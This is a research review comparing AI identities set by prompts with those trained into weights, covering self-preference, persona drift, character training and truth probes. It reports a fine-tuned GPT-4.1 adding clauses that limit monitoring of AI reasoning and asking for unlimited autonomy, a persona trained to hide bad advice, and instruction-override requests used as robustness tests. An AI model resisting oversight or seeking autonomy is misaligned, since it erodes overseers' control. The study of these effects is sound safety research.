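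Grok often gave an option the top rating on the grounds that it matched the system prompt, so it may only have treated the prompt as the correct answer. The ratings also concern hypothetical switches, and no model was trained to have any of the identities. The experiment does show that a few paragraphs of text can change a model's stated preference about what to be, even when the text makes little sense, and that the effect is weaker in some models than in others.

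The essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* gives a reason to expect training to produce some identities more effectively than a prompt would. A model told that it is John F. Kennedy cannot phone his wife or sign a cheque, and its fluency in every common programming language doesn't fit what is known about him. A model told that it is an AI assistant has users and a working Python interpreter, as an assistant would. Training in which a model acts and receives feedback should therefore favour accurate self-descriptions over false ones. Nobody has tested the essay's prediction that it would be difficult to train a model on many programming tasks and have it believe it is a president living in the 1960s.

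The essay also accepts that evidence doesn't settle some traits, so developers can choose them freely. Consciousness seems to be one of them. A program that fails to run can be evidence against being Kennedy, but a programming task gives a model no evidence about whether it is conscious. On this argument, there is no particular reason why a model would hold a claim of consciousness more firmly when trained to make it than when prompted to.

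### When an assigned name replaces a trained one

Names are easier to check, and they show how easily researchers can mistake a prompted identity for a trained one. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names after each. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o sorted 98% of the words in favour of GPT over Gemini. When they reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, which leaves out the website's system prompt, the figure was 53%, about what guessing would give. A researcher who saw only the website result could easily have attributed it to OpenAI's training.

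The missing prompt apparently begins by telling the model it is ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues added one such line, and the preference returned. They then told each model it was a competitor's product. They also had the models sort words such as "I" and "they" to see which name each model connected with itself.

| Model and rival | Name in the system prompt | "Me" words sorted towards true name | Pleasant words sorted towards true name |
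|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | True name | 98.1% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | Gemini | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | True name | 98.9% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | Claude | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | True name | 81.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | ChatGPT | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | True name | 76.9% | 89.5% |
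| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | Claude | 4.3% | 11.8% |

(The percentages also count "not me" and unpleasant words sorted towards the rival.)

GPT-4o adopted the false name completely, but training had established its real name so weakly that a leading question could replace it. Without a system prompt, both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash readily answered that they were Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude they were.

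Gemini's results are less one-sided. Telling it that it was Claude lowered its score on the "me" words by 73 points compared with the true name, while telling it that it was ChatGPT lowered the score by 37. If a firmly trained name were the whole explanation, both false names should have lowered the score equally. Something about the pair of names must matter too, perhaps how often GPT and Gemini appear together in the training data.

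Lehr and colleagues got similar results with Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose preference for their own names shrank or reversed when they received false ones. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen kept its trained name when the prompt gave it only a job. At least in word sorting, another name in the prompt seems to weaken or override the trained one. Nobody has yet varied how firmly a name is trained and measured how much prompting is needed to replace it.

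Training had a stronger influence than the assigned name on matters less closely tied to that name. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o still favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over OpenAI's Sam Altman, sorting only 38% of the words in Altman's favour. When it was told it was Gemini, that figure fell to 9%. Gemini favoured Pichai about 95% of the time whichever name it was given. The assigned name could shift these opinions, but it didn't replace what the models had learned about the two men.

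The models' preference for themselves also seems to come from the weights. When Lehr and colleagues replaced the names with words such as "me" and "them", GPT-4o and Gemini strongly preferred "me" without any system prompt. When a prompt told the models that they were Kingo, an invented model, they favoured Kingo. So training appears to link "me" with "good", and the prompt supplies the name that "me" stands for.

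Lehr and colleagues argue that this isn't role-play, because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect. That is a weak test, since a model can play ChatGPT and try to be fair at the same time. In another control, they told models that they were *not* ChatGPT, and the models often preferred the rival. This shows that mentioning a name isn't enough to make a model favour it. But the word "not" might itself make the name seem bad, so the result doesn't prove that the models had adopted an identity.

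### What models say and what they do

Sorting words has no practical consequences, so Lehr and colleagues also asked for advice on decisions. In one case they posed as a hospital representative and asked GPT-4o to rate the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When the system prompt called the model ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61; when the prompt called it Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. Across this case and two others, a job application and a proposal for security software, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned name in 20 of 24 tests. The differences in ratings were small, but changing a single line of text reversed some of the recommendations.

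Other prompts change how a model describes itself but little else. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted models to be agreeable. The models then scored much higher for agreeableness on a personality questionnaire (a regression coefficient of 3.95). The researchers also tested whether the models would change their answers to moral dilemmas when each dilemma was repeated with a user's opposing opinion. The agreeable persona had almost no effect on whether they did (a coefficient of 0.03, well within what chance would produce).

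Han and colleagues conclude that persona prompts steer only what models report about themselves. Their own results suggest that trained personas have a similar limit. They gave personality questionnaires to 12 post-trained models and compared the scores with behaviour such as risk-taking, stereotyping and overconfidence. The scores reflected the models' default personas, which come from training, and they predicted behaviour poorly. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. However, they made the comparison within each model, where scores differ only with prompt wording and random sampling, so there may have been little variation for a trait to explain.

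The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the prompt is more relevant to one task than to the other. The name in the prompt is directly relevant to a hospital's choice between GPT and Gemini, whereas an agreeable person can still stick to a moral judgement. When Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which the belief should matter, prompts usually changed behaviour as training did.

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar gap between words and behaviour. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) had five small models answer questions such as whether they feared death, and rewarded answers that expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness. They trained a second set with the reward reversed, so that both sets would have the same general side effects. When asked about the end of its existence, one Qwen3-4B model trained to express feelings described its anxiety,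 while its counterpart in the second set said it had no self to worry about. The two sets differed far less on standard tests. The models trained to express feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on a test of truthfulness and 0.2 to 1.6 points higher at giving correct answers when users stated opinions. The study can't show whether a desire to survive arises from other claims, as in Chua and colleagues' experiment, because the training included direct questions about survival. It also has no comparison with models that were only prompted to express feelings.

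Chua and colleagues did test how the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 acted. In one task, a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of language models. It sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring and protected the privacy of AI reasoning, but it did so openly and only when invited to make changes. It remained helpful on tasks it said it disliked, and the researchers never saw it sabotage one. In a separate test for emergent misalignment, it sometimes asked for unlimited autonomy in response to only one of ten prompts, and said it wanted this so it could keep helping users.

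The evidence for changed actions is also narrower than the evidence for changed opinions. The reader who proposed distillation pointed out that DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no effect on most topics related to safety research in the longer conversations. They also objected that the error bars were based on six observations each and did not account for randomness in the automated auditor. The most useful next step for the comparison with prompting would be to take a prompted and a distilled GPT-4.1 that object to monitoring equally strongly in conversation, give both the editing task, and count the clauses each one adds.

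## Whether the identity survives pressure and new settings

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) found, with 11 personas and three small models, that trained personas hold up better than prompted ones when a user tells the model to drop its persona. But some of the requests told the model to stop role-playing or to ignore earlier instructions, which hardly applies to a persona that was trained rather than prompted. So the result is better evidence that training changes a model's default behaviour than that it makes a trait stronger. Prompted personas also fade during long conversations, and trained ones can weaken when the model moves from chat to other tasks.

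### Training a character in three steps

Maiya and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Their personas included a sarcastic, a poetic, a sycophantic and a loving assistant, and a malicious one that hides bad advice in helpful-sounding answers.

The researchers began by writing a constitution for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. For example, one statement for the humorous assistant is that it finds ways to bring levity to serious topics.

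The second step was distillation. GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, received the constitution in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the small model to favour the larger model's reply over its own. Leaving out two terms that Maiya and colleagues added, one for stability and one to help the training carry over to new questions, the loss for each pair of replies is

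−log σ(β(Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected)),

where Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a reply, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), and β was 0.1. Both Δs start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the in-character reply by 10 and lowers that of the ordinary reply by 10, the loss falls to 0.13. The step therefore makes the model's original manner less likely as well as making the persona more likely.

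In the third step, introspection, the distilled model wrote about itself. It wrote 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts, which asked for things like a Wikipedia-style biography or a letter to an older version of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts produced the finished character. The texts add details that are not in the constitution. For example, a Llama model with the nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

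### Asking the model to drop the character

To test how robust the characters were, Maiya and colleagues had each model answer 500 questions in character. They then repeated the questions with one of eight instructions added, such as to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to its "real identity". A small language model trained as a classifier predicted which of the 11 personas had written each answer. Its F1 score is high if it identifies most of a persona's answers and rarely attributes other personas' answers to that persona. Random guessing would score about 0.09.

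One study compared full character training with distillation alone, with activation steering, and with a system prompt containing the constitution. The prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steering was much more robust in Llama and Gemma, but did poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned models had the highest scores on average across the three models, and full training did better than distillation alone.

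Maiya and colleagues conclude that training changes the assistant's persona more deeply than role-play does, and they compare the difference to that between an actor's performance on stage and their behaviour offstage. But the eight instructions require different things. One is to respond only in the way that "feels most like you". If training has made sarcasm the default, a sarcastic answer follows this instruction but violates another, which is to try very hard to respond neutrally. Averaging over all eight counts the sarcastic answer as a success in both cases. Separate scores for each instruction would show whether training only changed the default or also made the model worse at dropping a style on request, which few developers would want.

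The same instructions can cancel a prompted model's persona by telling the model to disregard it. "Ignore any previous stylistic instructions", for example, refers directly to the system prompt. Maiya and colleagues' system prompt described the traits as the assistant's identity and values, not as a role, but that wasn't enough to protect them. However, it included no instructions for what to do if a user asked the model to change, and a prompt that did might have held up better.

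The steering results also count against the idea that only a deep character survives. Steering adds the same vector to the activations whatever the user writes, so no instruction can cancel it by referring to it. Steering doesn't teach a model a character, yet it held up well in two of the three models. It may have failed in Qwen because of the steering strength, which Maiya and colleagues set by hand for each model, at 0.7, 4.0 and 525.

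A different experiment gives better evidence that training changes the default. Maiya and colleagues offered a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model inferred the choice from the reply. The researchers used these choices to rank about 150 traits for each of three models. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Training also made the models avoid traits opposed to their persona, even though the constitutions mainly describe the desired behaviour. A system prompt might shift these choices too, but the experiment didn't include one.

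### A second reply, and coherence

Maiya and colleagues also tried a gentler kind of pressure. The original model answered a question in its usual manner, the user wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next reply. Full training, which adds introspection to distillation, helped the model keep its character after a reply in a different voice. Compared with distillation alone, it raised the classifier's score for the second reply from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

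Both sets of scores come from trained models, so they don't show whether a prompted persona would have done worse. This would be worth testing because "Tell me more" doesn't mention role-play or earlier instructions, so its meaning can't cancel a system prompt. The earlier reply is only evidence for another persona, like the evidence Berczi and colleagues used against their Hitler persona.

A judge model compared two in-character answers to the same question, one from the fully trained version of a model and one from the prompted version, and picked the more coherent one. It picked the fully trained version's answer in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama, 93.4% for Qwen and 56.5% for Gemma. The Gemma figure has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is compatible with no difference. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma exaggerated less than the other two when prompted, which may be why its prompted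 answers did better.

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the model whose replies the trained versions had learned to imitate. Some of the trained versions' advantage could come from the judge preferring its own style, and some from learning to write from a larger model. Distilling each small model from a prompted copy of itself would remove both problems. Lambert (2025), a co-author of the study, also concedes in the article *Opening the black box of character training* that the classifier method "needs more investment".

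### Fading over a hundred rounds

A prompted persona can weaken over a long conversation even when nobody attacks it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models system prompts for eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. At ten points they copied the conversation so far and added test questions to the copy. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined. The longest conversations fitted easily within the models' context windows, so the persona's description was still in the prompt.

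Over the conversation, the models moved back towards the answers they gave with no persona rather than becoming erratic. The number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from ordinary ones fell by 41% from start to finish. When asked how to kill someone painfully, Gemma 3 27B played along as Lestat at the start but flatly refused after 102 rounds. Personas faded less in larger models, but still noticeably in the largest.

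One hypothesis, reviewed in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that personas drift because attention to the system prompt weakens as the text grows. If a model attended equally to every token, a persona description of 100 tokens would get 10% of the attention in a conversation of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.13% in one of 75,000 tokens, the length of Gemma 3 27B's longest conversation. Real models attend to tokens very unequally, so the actual decline could be much smaller.

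Length can't be the whole explanation, however. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared interviews about the character's life with conversations made up of ordinary requests for things like recipes and travel plans. The personas faded faster during the ordinary requests, even after the researchers allowed for differences in length. This fits the belief-dynamics model, which treats examples in the prompt as evidence about the persona. Under that model, a recipe written in a plain voice is evidence for the default assistant rather than for Lestat, whose persona the interview answers would reinforce.

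Trained personas drift as well. Lu and colleagues tracked the default assistant persona through long conversations and found that the model's activations moved away from it most often when the subject was therapy or philosophy, and generally stayed close to it when the subject was coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) nevertheless reports drift in long coding sessions, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Among 23 models from ten organisations, some drifted almost at once and one hardly at all. In that comparison, though, the models continued a transcript that another model had written, so it doesn't show how far each would drift in its own work. Replacing the transcript with a summary, as coding tools do when it gets too long, didn't reliably bring the persona back.

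*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

Each of these studies follows only one kind of persona. *Point of Order* (2025) compares prompted and fine-tuned versions, using models that simulate speakers in civic deliberation. It measures how much easier or harder it is to attribute a speech to the right speaker in late turns than in early ones. Fine-tuning cut the average size of this change from 0.128 to 0.080. This reduction was largest on one dataset, where in one condition a prompted GPT model's score fell by 0.448 and the fine-tuned version's rose by 0.127.

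This is the most relevant evidence on fading, but it isn't strong. Fine-tuning reduced drift in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. If neither method were better, a result at least that good would occur about 12% of the time, treating the comparisons as independent. Low drift also doesn't guarantee a good likeness, because a persona can be equally poor throughout. Some fine-tuned speakers became easier to recognise as the conversation went on, perhaps because their training examples included earlier dialogue, which the opening turns lacked.

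### Tool calls and emails

Another way to test an identity is to give the model a new kind of task. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made the best-matched comparison in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, putting the same constitution into the prompt and into the weights. Each model learned by on-policy distillation from a prompted copy of itself, so no outside model influenced the style.

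Their persona is cautious with its own money to a set degree. It values a gain of *x* dollars at −*e*^(−0.01*x*). A coin flip for $100 is worth the same to it as a sure $38, so it should take a sure $40 instead. But it should turn down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600. Because the formula determines the correct answer to each question, scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of style.

Training used 960 open-ended situations and no multiple-choice gambles with stated odds. Dhoot and colleagues tested the models on such gambles and five variations. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first for the prompted version and second for the trained one.

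| Task | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision inside a longer piece of work | 79 / 86 | 96 / 97 | 81 / 67 | 96 / 100 |
| Decision made through a tool call | 97 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 73 / 90 | 100 / 100 |
| Odds given in words | 97 / 100 | 100 / 97 | 81 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| Dividing up a budget freely | 56 / 75 | 72 / 86 | 58 / 56 | 42 / 0 |
| Gambles only just worth taking | 97 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 58 / 59 | 100 / 0 |

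In tool calls, the trained persona did at least as well as the prompted one in all four models. The original models, with neither persona, made the cautious choice in 33–73% of tool calls. Training can therefore carry a disposition from written advice into an agent's actions. The comparison may slightly favour training, because the table shows only the best of 12 trained versions of each model, next to its own prompted teacher. Each figure is based on 64 to 70 questions, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a real difference.

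Training was less successful on the standard multiple-choice gambles, where the average trained Gemma model roughly matched its prompted version but the average trained Qwen model fell well short of its own. Lambert likewise reports that Qwen's built-in personality is harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's.

Gemma-4-31B is the exception in the table. On every budget question, the trained version put nothing into the gamble, and it also refused every gamble that was only just worth taking. The constitution tells the model to write out a calculation before choosing, but training preserved the caution without this step. The trained version's median answer to the budget questions was two tokens long, compared with 764 for the prompted version.

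The two versions seem to differ in kind, because they scored the same on tool calls and as far apart as possible on the close gambles. But both scored 100% on tool calls, and at that ceiling a strong effect can't be distinguished from an excessive one. Testing weights saved earlier in training would help. If a less cautious checkpoint still did the calculation and accepted the close gambles, the problem was too much training.

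Trained style may carry over to new settings less well than trained decisions. An independent tester examined ten of the personas in the models that Maiya and colleagues released. In chat, the original classifier identified them with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94. The tester then had the same models do a longer task with tools that ended in sending an email. On the text of the emails, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, which is still well above guessing and above the 0.18 to 0.26 for models trained with distillation alone.

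The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may miss sarcasm that looks different in an email. A model may also have good reason to write plainly when it sends an email on a user's behalf. But much of the character came back when the tester removed the tools and asked only for a draft, which suggests that most of the loss came from the agent set-up. The test included no prompted personas, and a one-page constitution placed before a long list of tool instructions might have lost its effect just as badly.

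How far a trained persona spreads also depends on the persona. When Mukherjee and colleagues plotted fine-tuned models by their unsafe answers in two domains, the models fell on a common line, but sycophancy followed a different one. Models trained to flatter users who asked about law flattered those who asked about finance or sport about as often, while unsafe advice spread less readily. Limiting the size of the weight changes hardly altered the slope for unsafe advice, so within one method, strengthening the persona in other domains meant training it more strongly in the original domain. A similar plot of email scores against chat scores that included prompted models would show whether they lose more or less of their character in email than trained models with the same chat score.

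### Effects on other abilities

Persona prompts can make a model worse at following other instructions. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests in which users had assigned an expert role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and made a copy of each without the role. Both versions contained the same checkable demands, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. Adding the role cut the share of answers that met every demand by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 30 for Llama 3.3 70B, with the other six models in between. Longer answers didn't explain the drop. The role also increased the expert depth of most models' answers, by up to 20 points.

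Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a similar drawback with fictional characters. Models playing them usually followed instructions less accurately than the same models without a persona. As the models kept to their characters less during the interviews, the quality of their answers to general instructions returned to normal.

Character training appears to harm performance much less. Maiya and colleagues ran three of their personas through five standard benchmarks and concluded that only the malicious one notably reduced performance, which they had expected because its constitution encourages misleading answers. But the loving persona also lowered Qwen's score for truthfulness from 54.7% to 47.4%, and it raised Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, from 59.5% to 70.0%. Most other changes for the two benign personas were within about three points.

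But these results can't be compared with the 17 to 30 points, because both the tests and the personas differ. The benchmarks score a model by the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers, so the model never writes a reply in which a poetic or sarcastic manner could break a rule about commas. A cardiologist's role changes what an answer should contain, while a loving manner mostly changes its tone. A fair test would give Ji and colleagues' demands to two models, one with a constitution in its prompt and one that had learned the same constitution by distillation.

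Dhoot and colleagues also found little change in general knowledge. On average, their trained models stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the originals on MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice exam. But other dispositions shifted. All four models became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of this preference rose from 33% to an average of 72%.

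Not all of that came from the cautious persona. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained the same model to be the friendly keeper of a small-town mineral museum, and its preference for immediate rewards rose to 53%. Training four models on the museum keeper persona also raised their rate of answers in favour of acquiring wealth from between 71% and 81% to about 93% in all four, though its constitution contains nothing about money.

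## Whether the model believes what its persona says

A language model playing Charles Darwin may write that light travels through an invisible ether, as physicists of Darwin's time thought. Without the persona, the same model writes that there is no ether. The persona changes what the model writes, but it may not change what the model treats as true when it has to reason from the claim or defend it. If prompted personas changed only the writing, and trained personas also changed what the model treats as true, ordinary conversation might never reveal the difference.

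Researchers who study this count a model as believing a claim if it uses the claim in its reasoning, keeps to it when someone objects, and represents it internally much as it represents facts it has learned. A model could pass all three tests without having beliefs the way people do.

### Truth probes and tests of conviction

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers collect simple statements, half of them false, such as claims about which country a city is in. They run the model on each statement and record the activations at its last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They then fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight for every number in the activation vector. For activations *h*, the probe's score is

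*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The higher the score, the more probable it is, according to the probe, that the statement is true. The weights also define a direction in activation space, often called the truth direction.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a typical method, using 1,600 statements about cities, Spanish translations, comparisons of numbers and general facts. On statements not used to fit it, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.966. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

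Raw scores are hard to compare across models, because a chat format or a round of training can move all of them up or down. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore put the scores on a common scale, with the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1:

*c* = (*s* − *s*_false) / (*s*_true − *s*_false).

Suppose false statements average −4 and true ones average +4. On a scale where the false average is 0 and the true average is 1, a claim that scores −1 is at 0.375. If training raises its score to −0.6 without changing the averages, the claim moves to 0.425. The lift is the difference, 0.05, so training has moved the claim a twentieth of the way from the false average to the true one.

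Both behavioural tests begin by writing the claim into the conversation as if the model had already made it. In the challenge test, the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and a judge model decides whether the assistant defends the claim. In the generalisation test, the user asks a further question whose answer depends on the claim, and the judge decides whether the reply is consistent with the claim.

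### Telling a model a fact and training it on one

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted these tests from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, who studied single false facts rather than personas. The 24 facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues gave them to Llama 3.3 70B by three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
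- **Editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed selected weights to replace one association with another.
- **SDF.** The model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Editing did badly throughout. Prompting and SDF both got the model to use most of the facts in its work. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F carried the error into related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

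Beliefs instilled by SDF held up better under pressure than beliefs instilled by prompting. In one test, the models were told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted models' belief fell substantially, while the SDF models' belief hardly changed. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the false fact for four turns. Prompted models often conceded, but SDF models often argued back with supporting details from their training documents. SDF was less reliable for the most absurd facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

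This is better evidence than Maiya and colleagues' tests, because neither challenge refers to the model's prompt. The warning mentions fine-tuning, which applies only to the SDF models, and the debate is about the fact itself. The prompted models still had one disadvantage, because the doubtful claim was in their prompt, where they could single it out. The amounts of text were also very unequal, with one prompt for the prompted models and 40,000 documents for the SDF models.

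An ordinary truth probe did not distinguish prompting from SDF. With both, it usually classified the false version of a fact as true and the correct version as false, except for the most absurd facts. Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model, left another 20 facts alone, and trained probes to detect the implanted falsehoods, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, except the most plausible ones implanted by SDF, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

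If a probe identifies a fact as false, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up traces of this.

### Fifteen people from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues applied the same approach to their 15 historical personas, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides. For each persona they used 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as the one about the ether, and 120 equally false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. The second set is a control, because a persona that merely made the model more gullible should raise scores on both sets.

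They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B the personas in four ways: a system prompt, up to 32 biographical facts in the prompt, SFT on 300 answers in character, and character training. They also tested a fifth method, emergent misalignment, which involved no historical persona. Those models were trained on bad medical advice and tested on harmful or false claims such as Holocaust denial.

| Training | Shift towards "true", Llama / Qwen | Claims defended, Llama / Qwen | Claims used in reasoning, Llama |
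|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers in character | 0.05 / 0.04 | 14% / 17% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 / 0.089 | 62% / 42% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 / 0.15 | 56% / 43% | 82% |

The system prompt and the biographical facts produced even fewer defences than SFT. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the model is only playing a role in all three cases, because its representation of truth barely changes. Character training comes closer to changing what the model believes, and emergent misalignment comes closer still.

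If these results are right, the kind of training matters more than whether the identity is in the prompt or the weights. SFT changes the weights, as character training does, but its results look much more like those of a prompt.

The SFT models did not simply agree with every objection. After SFT, Llama defended true statements from the persona's era 65% of the time, compared with 14% for the persona's false beliefs and 0.5% for the controls. It also often stayed in character while withdrawing a claim, as the real Darwin might have done. Character training made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. SFT and the two kinds of prompt had no significant effect of this sort on the probe.

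### How far the figures can be compared

The three shifts in the table don't all measure the same thing. The 0.05 for SFT is the rise in the persona's false beliefs compared with the original model. The 0.124 for character training is how much more those beliefs rose than the controls did. That figure also comes from layer 30 of Llama, where a probe trained on plain sentences did no better than chance on sentences in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked, this gap between the beliefs and the controls was 0.201 after character training and close to zero after SFT. On Qwen, it was 0.089 after character training and 0.047 after SFT. The gap is therefore still larger after character training, by a wide margin on Llama and a modest one on Qwen.

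That lead depends on fitting a new probe to each trained model. The methods rank differently if the original model's probe is used for all of them. The two columns use different scales, so figures can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Llama, gap in raw scores | Qwen, gap on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.86 | 0.033 |
| 32 biographical facts | 0.46 | 0.033 |
| SFT on answers in character | 0.93 | 0.089 |
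| Character training | 0.56 | 0.050 |

On Llama, the system prompt and SFT score almost the same. On Qwen, both trained versions score higher than both prompted ones, which is closer to a split between prompting and training, although all four gaps are small.

Character training falls behind SFT here because it changed the truth direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Between the truth directions of the original and trained Llama, it averaged 0.82 after SFT, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. The original probe may therefore miss part of what character training did, but a new probe might pick up something other than truth. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for one such confusion by removing the direction that separates a persona's beliefs from the controls, and 61% of Llama's gap remained.

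The SFT and character-trained models kept their persona prompt during these tests. This strengthens the conclusion about SFT, since even the prompt and the training together produced little belief. However, the tests don't show how often the character-trained model would defend the ether if its prompt didn't mention Darwin.

The figure of 0.28 for emergent misalignment overstates the method's overall effect, because it is the average for the two categories of statement that rose most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Over all 13 categories tested on Llama, the average rise was about 0.11. The 56% of claims defended, however, covers all 13, including harmless ones such as false statements about capital cities, which the misaligned models also defended at high rates. The training therefore produced some stubbornness, but that can't be its only effect, because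 Llama defended true statements just 35% of the time.

The rise in the atrocity categories was larger with more harmful training: 0.21 after 4,000 examples of bad medical advice, 0.28 after about 7,000, and 0.51 in a model trained on three harmful datasets. To check whether the amount of training explained some of the gap between misalignment and role-play, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to be Ada Lovelace with the same number of examples and the same settings as the misaligned ones. The Lovelace models defended 2% to 10% of their claims, compared with 33% to 49% for the misaligned models, so the amount of training doesn't explain that difference. But these settings included a learning rate one-twentieth of that in the main SFT experiment, so the control is weak evidence about whether more intensive SFT would match character training.

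Finally, the probe may partly measure plausibility. After SFT, Llama's score for the personas' false beliefs was 0.43, which means it was already about 0.38 in the original model. Sentences about the ether resemble true sentences about physics, which could explain the original score even though the original Llama presumably didn't partly believe in the ether.

### When the prompt changes what the probe measures

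Applying a truth probe to a prompted model is also difficult because the instructions can change how the activations represent truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after an instruction to judge whether they were correct. For simple facts, the two sets of probes found almost unrelated directions in the activations.

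Some truth probes track whether a reply follows instructions more than whether it is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, then offered it two replies, a correct "(13)" and an incorrect "[11]". On a set of such questions, the usual truth probe had an AUROC of 0.07, so it nearly always scored the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the right answer that didn't. This matters for personas because a model playing a flat-earther is also following instructions when it says the Earth is flat.

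Von Klinski and colleagues then gave Llama 3.3 70B prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and placed both true and false answers after them. The usual probe distinguished them only slightly better than chance, at 0.61. A new probe reached 0.98 after training that included cases where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, which separated truth from obedience to the prompt. The model's ordinary view of the facts is therefore still present in its activations while it plays a flat-earther, which supports the idea that a prompted role is shallow. The result doesn't rule out that the model also represents the flat-earther's view, and the study included no personas trained into the weights.

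A conversation can have a much deeper effect than a one-line role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, took existing dialogues in which a model comes to speak as a conscious being or a god, and replayed them to Gemma 3 27B. They then asked yes-or-no questions and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. They calculated a margin,

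margin = Σ [*s*(factual answer) − *s*(non-factual answer)],

summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe now treats the false answers as the factual ones.

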